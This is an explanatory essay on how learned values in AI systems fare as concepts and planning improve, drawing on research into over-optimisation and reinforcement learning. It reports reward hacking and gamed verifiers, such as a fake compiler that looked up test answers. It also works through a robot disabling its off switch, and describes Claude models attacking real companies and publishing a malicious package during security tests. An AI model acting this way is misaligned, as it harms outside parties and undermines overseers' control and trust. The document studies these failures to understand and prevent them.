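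Language models from different developers also differ in some politically loaded features. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), researchers trained one dictionary of features on two models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and modified the method to pick out features that only one model has. They found a feature in Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and one in Llama that controls narratives of American exceptionalism. These differences probably reflect training data or developers' choices more than different ways of categorizing the world, but they show that two capable models don't need to share every concept that shapes their opinions.

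### What happens to value-related features in language models

In current systems, researchers can follow a concept through training by looking for its direction in the network's activity. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they had the model write about a character with the trait and one with the opposite trait, and took the difference in average activity. They then added this difference to the model's activity while it wrote, to see whether the trait became stronger.

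Usable directions appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining, and they still steered the finished chat model. The model learned almost everything it knows in between, so this is the best evidence that a value-related concept can survive a huge gain in capability. But the directions moved a long way. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. (Two random directions in such a large space would be almost at right angles.)

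The content of the traits also changed. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues had another model classify the evil texts, cruelty for its own sake became more common early in pretraining. The later concept of evil was therefore recognisably related to the earlier one, but not identical. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most directions also carried over, but early directions for evil had almost no effect on the finished version. All of these are traits of characters that the model can portray, which is weaker than a disposition of the model itself.

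Other researchers train a probe on one version of a model and apply it unchanged to a later one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. Each had two successors, one distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and one that its developer had trained for chat. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes still worked about as well. On the main test set, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

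It is less clear what had survived. On a second test set, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of prompts that sound harmful but are benign, so they were partly detecting alarming language. A learned value could attach to the wrong successor concept, for example "sounds harmful" instead of "is harmful", and a probe that responds to both can't show which one the later model would act on.

Probes do not always transfer this well. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), fine-tuning made frozen probes less accurate, but retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the loss. The model still represented the distinction, but in a different direction. Training aimed at privacy did the most damage to probes for private information. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model went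 through RL on coding tasks, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. These probes read facts about the current state of a task, not anything like a value. Tsatsos, by contrast, found that the available RL versions of the four base models had barely changed internally, so how far RL moves concepts seems to depend on the training run.

A learned value could fail in the same way as a frozen probe. Later layers of a network read concepts from earlier ones, and training adjusts both together as long as the task uses the connection. If a developer trains a model on code for months, that training may rarely involve the model's disposition about privacy. The concept of privacy could then shift while the disposition that reads it stays the same. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the analogy suggests that values are most at risk from conceptual change when training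 doesn't exercise them.

RL can also increase an existing concept's influence on behaviour. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) studied a direction in Qwen3-4B that separates good from bad outcomes, before and after the model learned to solve mazes. Removing the direction reduced a measured effect on the model's output by 1.8 percent before training and 19.3 percent after. RL seems to have attached behaviour to a concept the model already had. The result comes from a single training run, and "good" here means only that the model can expect more reward.

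*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of 7 to 8 billion weights before and after training on human preferences. It measured how much the internal activity rotates from one layer to the next. The training increased this rotation by an average of 1.74 for normative concepts, such as justice, and 1.47 for factual ones. But the largest increase was for "war", which the benchmark counts as factual. The measure shows where preference training changes a network most, but not whether any earlier value survived the change.

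### What models say before and after training

The remaining studies measure only the models' answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on contested topics throughout their training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, set most of the models' opinions, often very early in that stage. When a Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak in the first 9 percent of the training. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed the models' opinions little, because the two answers in a pair tended to express similar opinions.

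Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave copies of a Llama model different political leanings and then tried to remove them. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers worked for every initial leaning. On balanced data, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers, left the models close to where they started. For some starting points, no mixture of data restored balance when the training sequence included RL.

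Some of these experiments changed the models' opinions and others did not, but none involved a large gain in capability. So if a value changes during a conceptual jump, the cause may be the training data rather than a change in the concept behind the value.

That problem is most serious in comparisons between generations. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put questions based on the World Values Survey to 106 language models and scored the answers on ten basic values. From GPT-2 to GPT-5, and in successive versions of Qwen and Llama, each model's answers became more tightly clustered. Zhang and colleagues report that successive releases have different value profiles, but their rankings show some continuity. Stimulation came first for all six GPT models listed from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B had the same top three values in a different order.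 Similar answers may mean only that a company used similar methods twice, because developers usually train a new generation from scratch and then shape its behaviour again.

No experiment has isolated the effect of a conceptual jump on a learned value. In every study of language models described here, concepts, skills and values could change together. A cleaner test would use an agent with separate networks for its world model and its value, and a planner that stays fixed. Researchers could reward it for collecting red cubes while its world model is too coarse to separate colour from shape. They would then freeze the value network and train only the world model, on scenes in which colour and shape vary independently. After that, they would offer the agent red eggs and blue cubes. If it consistently collected the eggs, its value would have attached to colour, and if it consistently collected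 the cubes, to shape. Erratic choices would suggest an ambiguous value. If the agent ignored both kinds of object and red cubes too, it would probably have lost the value. A second copy of the agent, with the old world model and a deeper search, would show how much of the change better planning could cause by itself.

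## How stronger planning can break a learned value without new concepts

A stronger search can make a learned value lead to outcomes the designers didn't want, even if the agent's concepts and values stay the same. Suppose the maintenance robot learned to favour outcomes in which no fault alarm is sounding. During training it could plan only three steps ahead, and every three-step plan that silenced an alarm was a repair. Now it can plan thirty steps ahead, and some of the new plans end with the robot unplugging the alarm in the control room while the machine stays broken. The robot already had the concepts of an alarm and a plug, and it still ranks outcomes the same way.

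The robot picks the plan p in P with the highest V(M(p)). The value V and the designers' intention agree on every plan in the old set P but disagree on some plans in the larger set. Tests of the old robot would not have shown the disagreement, because it never found those plans.

"No alarm" is a proxy, a stand-in for what the designers want. Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on a proxy that what it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

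### What more search does to an imperfect score

More search doesn't always do harm. Suppose each plan's score is its true worth plus an error, and the two are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The agent sees only the scores and picks the highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the share of a high score that reflects true worth is, on average,

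Var(worth) / (Var(worth) + Var(error)),

which is one half here. The best of 10 plans has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected true worth of 1.09. For the best of 1,000 plans, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The score overstates the plan's worth by more and more, but the designers still gain from the extra search.

Now suppose that one plan in 1,000 also contains a loophole that adds 20 points to its score and nothing to its worth.

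| Plans compared | Expected true worth, normal errors | Expected true worth, with rare loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

An agent that compares 10 plans almost never finds a loophole. With 1,000 plans, it finds at least one 63 percent of the time and then always chooses a plan that has one, although such plans are on average no better than a plan picked at random. The expected worth of its choice falls further as it compares more plans, reaching a low of about 0.62 at roughly 2,500. It then recovers slowly because every loophole adds the same 20 points, so when several plans have one, the agent can pick the best of them.

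There is no such recovery if some loopholes are far larger than others, since the agent will go for the largest. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and true worth has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

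E[worth | worth + error ≥ t] → E[worth] as t → ∞.

If the errors have heavy tails, plans with extremely high scores are worth no more on average than plans in general, because an extreme score is more likely to come from a single enormous error. If the errors have very thin tails and worth has no upper limit, average worth grows without bound as scores rise, because an extreme score then usually requires a large worth as well as a large error.

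The harm from a planning jump therefore depends on both the errors in the learned value and the strength of the search. Both theorems assume that a plan's worth is independent of the error in its score, and Kwa and colleagues expect this assumption to fail in practice. If what raises a plan's score also lowers its worth, as when a robot spends its time hiding faults, more search can lead to a plan that is worse than average.

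Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, networks that predict how much people will like an answer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and even a deliberate search for high-scoring nonsense gained little. These results are reassuring about those two models, but an agent that can edit its own tests can produce a huge scoring error much more easily.

### Over-optimisation in language models

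Best-of-n selection is a clean test of the mechanism, because the model that writes the answers doesn't change. To avoid the cost of human judges, Gao and colleagues treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, had a language model write n answers to each prompt, and let a small reward model choose. As n grew, the true score first rose and later fell. It fitted the formula

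R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here α measures the initial benefit of selection and β the damage that builds up, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). d grows slowly with n, from 1.2 at n = 10 to 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. With RL against the same reward models, the true score also rose and then fell, but followed a slightly different formula.

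Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that strong selection favours answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with them the true score would keep rising.

Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, but later work finds the same pattern. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that with n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1 percent of scores. Developers usually grade reward models on their average accuracy, which is a poor guide to their accuracy in that top 1 percent. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in models that control robots, selection increasingly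 favours actions with over-optimistic scores as the number of candidates grows.

### Thresholds

The decline can also be sudden. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained RL agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings. In one setting, the agent controls a car that joins a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of the traffic. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the slip road, so the motorway traffic never has to slow down. This raises the average speed, but it also raises the average journey time because the passengers in the stopped car are stuck.

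Five of the nine faulty rewards led more capable agents to do worse by the true measure, and in four of these cases the change was abrupt. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. Other faulty rewards did no harm. In a flying game, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible flew more skilfully as their networks grew, and their true score also rose.

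Pan and colleagues mostly varied the size of the network, and a larger network may also learn new concepts, so their results don't test planning alone. In one check that comes closer, they kept the network the same size and let the agent control the car's acceleration more finely. The faulty reward stayed about the same, while the true reward fell.

### Reasoning models and coding agents

Researchers can vary the amount of search more directly in reasoning models, by changing how long a model thinks before it answers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The automatic checker tested only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains would also pass. To catch such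 lists, the team renamed the trains and checked whether the answer still worked, as a real rule would.

At its lowest reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found real rules for about 55 percent of 1,000 tasks and never gave a list that the checker wrongly accepted. At its highest, it found real rules for about 80 percent, and the checker wrongly accepted more than 80 lists. More reasoning helped overall, but it also changed how the model failed. At the highest effort, the checker accepted about 40 percent of its failures. Some of GPT-5's lists were written in the form of a general rule.

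Models seem to cheat mostly when they can't find an honest solution. Most of the lists came from the harder tasks, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most of the five models it tested cheated more as puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi became harder. Better planning could therefore increase or reduce cheating, since it makes both honest and dishonest solutions easier to find.

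Extra search helps less on long programming tasks. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. One submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the answers to the visible tests. Further rounds of search did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

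The gap overstates deliberate cheating, because an agent that honestly tries to make the features work together but fails will also have one. But the consequence is the same for a developer who relies on the visible tests.

### Blocking one plan at a time

Forbidding each bad plan once somebody notices it may not work. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if the designers add a penalty to rule out the agent's highest-scoring plan, the next best may be an almost identical plan that just escapes the penalty. For example, if the engineers penalise the car for stopping on the slip road, it might creep forward at walking pace, which has nearly the same effect on the motorway traffic.

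*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the agent probably chose the forbidden behaviour because it scored highly by the agent's own standard. Similar plans are likely to score well too. A weak planner may not find them, so the penalty appears to have solved the problem. If the agent's planning then improves, the problem can come back in a new form, even though neither the agent's learned value nor the penalty has changed.

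*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general version of the argument. In its hypothetical example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that it still passes the tests. Random changes to the code would almost certainly have been harmless, because doing this much damage takes skill.

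Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about the designers' preferences a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ (1/a) × D(s ‖ b).

Here

- a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, taking the most attainable outcome,
- s is the level of performance that counts as safe,
- b is roughly the performance of an agent that pursues an arbitrary objective,
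- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips with probabilities s and b.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that designers could never supply enough information, but this depends heavily on the numbers. With a = one in a million, s = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. They reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes. The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the rest. Real systems generalise much better than that, though perhaps not always as their designers would like.

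### Resources and the off switch

Long-range planning can also give an agent reasons to do things that its value doesn't cover. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, because both are useful for almost any goal. These incentives are instrumental, meaning that the agent wants resources and self-protection as means to its other goals.

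Suppose the maintenance robot earns one point for every step it works, and at each step there is a 1 percent chance that somebody switches it off for good. It could spend five steps disabling the switch, during which it earns nothing and might still be switched off. If it plans H steps ahead, it expects

99 × (1 − 0.99^H) points if it leaves the switch alone,

0.99⁵ × (H − 5) points if it disables the switch.

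With a horizon of 10 steps, leaving the switch alone scores 9.5 points and disabling it scores 4.8. Disabling it becomes the better choice at 39 steps, and at 100 steps it scores 90, compared with 63 for leaving the switch alone. The robot's concepts haven't changed, and its value doesn't include anything about switches at either horizon. The same reasoning applies to money or computing power, which take time to acquire and help only if the plan is long enough to use them.

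The robot would leave the switch alone if it cared only about finishing today's repair, or if it ranked obedience well above work. But obedience is a learned value too, and the robot may have learned only a proxy for it, such as "don't disable the switch". It might then keep people from the switch by locking the door to the room it is in.

### The Claude cybersecurity incidents

In 2026, several Claude models from the AI company Anthropic broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret on a target machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three of the incidents. Anthropic initially saw them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their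 targets were part of a simulation. In a September alignment assessment, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded that this view had given too much weight to what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that a user of the target system would regularly install a certain Python package, and that nobody had yet registered the package's name on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number and tried to use credentials for payment services, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all of them security companies' scanners. One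 of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a real company's database.

The model planned competently over a long range, and its search for money looks like a response to an instrumental incentive. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. The model also had the concept of a real system. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence out of context, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning at only about 1 percent of its actions.

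Anthropic tested whether the model had published the package because it thought everything was simulated, which it could have done while still caring about outsiders. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model committed to the plan and added evidence that the target was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. The model seems to have valued avoiding harm it was certain of, but to have given very little weight to harm that was merely possible.

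The model's beliefs may also have adapted to its plan. When asked how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5 percent. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent. The simple picture of an agent, in which a world model makes predictions and a value ranks them, doesn't account for a plan changing the agent's predictions. If an agent can settle on whatever reading of the evidence lets its plan continue, better reasoning may only help it justify continuing. Anthropic found no proof that the model was knowingly dishonest, and its measurements of the model's internal activity were only weakly suggestive.

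Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The main failure was that the model assumed it had permission and showed little interest in checking.

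The incidents don't show that a planning jump caused the harm. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, while the newer and more capable Mythos 5.1 did so in 33 percent. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 did worse partly because its training left out some tasks that rewarded stopping at legitimate obstacles. Planning skill still mattered, because a weaker planner with the same indifference to possible harm would probably have given up when PyPI required an email address.

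### Limiting the search

If too much search does the damage, developers could use less. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that plain best-of-n selection is optimal by one standard measure if n is well chosen, and describes a modified version that doesn't get worse as n grows. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation can beat doing nothing, however little information the proxy contains. The law doesn't specify the right amount, and designers would need some way of measuring true worth to find it.

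An agent could also choose at random from a good set of plans. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 10 percent of plans that a trusted process would generate. In the example with rare loopholes, this quantilizer picks a loophole only 1 percent of the time, and its choices are worth about 1.23 on average, however many plans it compares. This is safer than picking the best of 1,000 plans, but it gives up some of the benefit of a moderate search.

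A similar method picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. In the robot experiments, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that this helped only modestly and that the best setting depended on the type of error.

During RL, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from the model they started with. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed scores, the penalty may not protect against reward hacking at all. A model can earn a high average reward with little penalty by behaving almost exactly as before and very rarely doing one thing that gets an enormous score.

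Any limit also has to account for improvements in the planner, because a cap on the number of attempts or reasoning steps does not stop a newer model from searching better within each attempt.

### Better proxies

Designers could instead reduce the errors. A model that Helff and colleagues trained against the original checker learned to submit lists, but an otherwise identical model did not when the checker also tested its answers on renamed trains. Designers could also lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that a penalty of this kind let best-of-n selection keep improving as n grew.

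These fixes work well when somebody knows what the error looks like. Improving a proxy by collecting more human judgements is slower. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is how far optimisation may move the system from its starting point. They derived this from a simplified model of the problem and found that it fitted experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion weights very well.

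Once data limits the gain, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons, M, to roughly its fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. A jump in planning immediately increases the amount of optimisation, K, but leaves M unchanged. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and may do harm.

### Planners that work out what people meant

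A better planner might also use its skill to infer what its designers wanted, and there is good evidence for this. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, and the full GPT-5 fooled the train checker on only 4 of 1,000 tasks, far fewer than GPT-5 mini at high effort. Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion weights over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion.

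But these comparisons are between different models, which may differ in concepts and training as well as planning. When researchers gave the same model more search, reward hacking often increased, as it did with GPT-5 mini's longer reasoning and with best-of-n selection. Better models may therefore hack less because they understand the task better, even though more search by itself makes hacking more likely. Pan and colleagues' larger networks are an exception, but those agents had no instructions to interpret and learned only from the faulty reward.

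An agent's skill at inferring what people meant will affect its choices only if it also cares about what they meant. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents should keep learning people's preferences while they work, instead of pursuing a fixed objective. Such a planner would have a reason to ask questions and accept correction, provided it doesn't treat a person's approval as the goal itself.

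Claude Opus 4.7 shows that an agent can have the skill without using it. When Anthropic paused the model's attack on the real company and asked whether it had permission, it usually said yes. When asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not extend that far. It had almost never raised the question itself during the attack.

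## What current training methods add to language models

New concepts and better planning threaten learned values in different ways, so it matters which kind of gain pretraining, RL and distillation each produce.

The question is most pressing for RL because developers now rely on it heavily. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. After pretraining, the two models had about the same error at predicting text, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from RL. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capability index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

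### Many attempts at the same problem

To find out what RL added, researchers usually give the trained model and its base model many attempts at the same problems and compare their pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for a planner that draws plans at random.

Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems. RL raises this to 50 percent for 80 of the problems and lowers it to zero for the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 2 percent on average and the trained model 40 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves more than 99 percent and the trained model only 80 percent. RL has made the model much better at selecting solutions it could already produce, but the model can no longer solve 20 of the problems.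 If the trained model instead solved problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had, RL would have added a new ability.

This is one way to test whether more search closes the gap, and it works well for separating a new ability from better selection. It is a poorer test of whether a model has gained a concept, because a base model can succeed without the concept. Suppose a programmer who has never heard of race conditions finds such a bug in 1 percent of attempts, and learning the concept raises this to 90 percent. Given 256 attempts (k = 256), the programmer would find the bug at least once 92 percent of the time even without the concept, so the scores with and without it would look similar.

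A base model can also fail without lacking a concept. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right with probability 0.8, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If the probability rose to 0.99 per step, the model would succeed 61 percent of the time. That would look like a new ability, although the model had only become more reliable at each step.

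A pass@k result means little unless k is realistic and somebody has checked the reasoning. A model may reach the right number by wrong reasoning, and with an astronomically large k even random typing would solve every problem.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests. In the comparison, a model solved a problem if at least one of its attempts was correct. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model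 with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They also found that the base model was already reasonably likely to produce the RL-trained model's reasoning. Distilled models, in contrast, often solved problems that their base models could not.

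Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, explain how RL could first narrow what a model can do and later widen it. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. With their formula slightly rearranged, one round of RL changes the score of token v, on average, in proportion to

π(v) × (A(v) − Ā).

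Here π(v) is the current probability of token v, A(v) measures how well attempts that use v turn out, and Ā is the average of A over all tokens, weighted by π.

Suppose a model can start a problem in three ways. It chooses an ordinary method half the time and succeeds with it 80 percent of the time. It chooses a hopeless method 49.9 percent of the time. It chooses an excellent method, which always works, 0.1 percent of the time. Training then raises the ordinary method's score about 330 times as fast as the excellent one's. In practice the excellent method is at an even greater disadvantage, because a model that makes 16 attempts per problem will usually never try it.

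Once the model uses the ordinary method almost every time, that method's reward is no longer above average. Whenever the model tries the excellent method, training makes that method more likely and the ordinary one less likely. Training can therefore narrow the range of problems a model solves at first, then may widen it if training continues. Yao and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a toy example, but in a real training run a rare method might disappear before it becomes common.

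In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. They gave the base model 64 attempts at each, and it solved all 29. This supports Yue and colleagues' claim, but the test was fairly easy because the base model already solved these problems 23.5 percent of the time on a single attempt.

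Du and colleagues also trained a single dictionary of features on another small base model and its RL checkpoints together, to follow each feature through training. Only about ten features changed much. Most of those that grew stronger concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas.

When Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the base model's activity, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5 to 19.2 percent, compared with 17.5 percent after RL. Accuracy changed much less under a lenient grader that ignored the format. Much of what RL taught this model was therefore how to format its answers. But another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy under the lenient grader from 30 to 40.8 percent, which suggests that longer RL does improve reasoning.

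### Problems the base model never solves

The best evidence that RL can go beyond the base model comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Sun and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the machines, so the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the machine has to recognise tapes that contain a particular pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, so its average chance of success on each attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000.

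Ordinary RL can't help with such puzzles because it learns from differences in reward, and every attempt scores zero. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still produced almost no complete solutions. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test. Fewer than 1 percent did for about 450 more steps, but then the success rate rose abruptly, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

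It is less clear whether the model gained a concept. The rules of the puzzle define the tapes, the colours and the two special machine parts, so the model may only have learned to combine these reliably. Or it may have formed a new concept, such as "how much of the pattern has matched so far", that makes the puzzles easy. The pass@k results fit both explanations.

A second set of tasks tested transfer by having models write programs that simulate bouncing balls. RL helped with harder versions of the training problems and with new combinations of trained skills. It helped much less with problems that needed a qualitatively different solution, which Sun and colleagues call "transformative" after Boden's account of creativity. RL seems to have taught the models to extend and combine what they knew more than to see the problems in a new way.

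*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Cai, Fang and colleagues (June 2026), describes another way around the problem of zero rewards. They sample 256 answers per problem to find which problems a model can barely solve and which it can't solve at all. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 of these, the model learns to imitate them, and RL continues on problems of suitable difficulty. Three rounds of this raised pass@256 on competition mathematics by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

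This is weaker evidence for RL than it looks, because imitating the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation. The scores are also suspiciously low. One of the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, on its first attempt, although DeepSeek reported 86 percent when it released the model. Something in the test conditions must have lowered the model's score, and part of the gain may come from learning to cope with those conditions.

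The findings on whether RL gives models new abilities conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Ordinary RL mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions that it already finds occasionally. With partial credit, a teacher's help or much longer training, the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they may underestimate what RL does for larger models.

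### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to recreate reasoning models by steering their base models. They used nine pairs, each with a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained with RL and four by distillation. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained first on examples of reasoning and then with RL.

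The researchers first sorted each reasoning model's sentences by function, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. To avoid choosing the categories themselves, they averaged the model's activity over each sentence and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages. The versions they used had between 5 and 15 features, and each feature served as a category.

Next, they ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and looked for places where the two models predicted different tokens. For each category, they searched for a direction that, when added to the base model's activity, would make it predict the reasoning model's token. A small extra network learned how strongly to add each direction.

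They then let both models work on new problems together. When the models agreed on the next token, this hybrid used it. When they disagreed, the reasoning model's activity determined the category, and the hybrid steered the base model in the matching direction before it wrote the next token. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

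For example, the largest base model solved 69.5 percent of GSM8K problems, the hybrid 95.5 percent and the RL-trained model 97.2 percent, so the hybrid recovered about 94 percent of the RL-trained model's gain over the base model. The table gives the recovery for all nine pairs. The last two columns are separate sets of competition problems.

| Training | Weights in the reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
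|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.5 billion | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| RL | 1.5 billion | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| RL | 7 billion | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| RL | 32 billion | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| Distillation | 1.5 billion | −3% | 6% | −9% |
| Distillation | 8 billion | −3% | 1% | −6% |
| Distillation | 14 billion | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| Distillation | 32 billion | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| Both | 32 billion | 29% | 14% | 16% |

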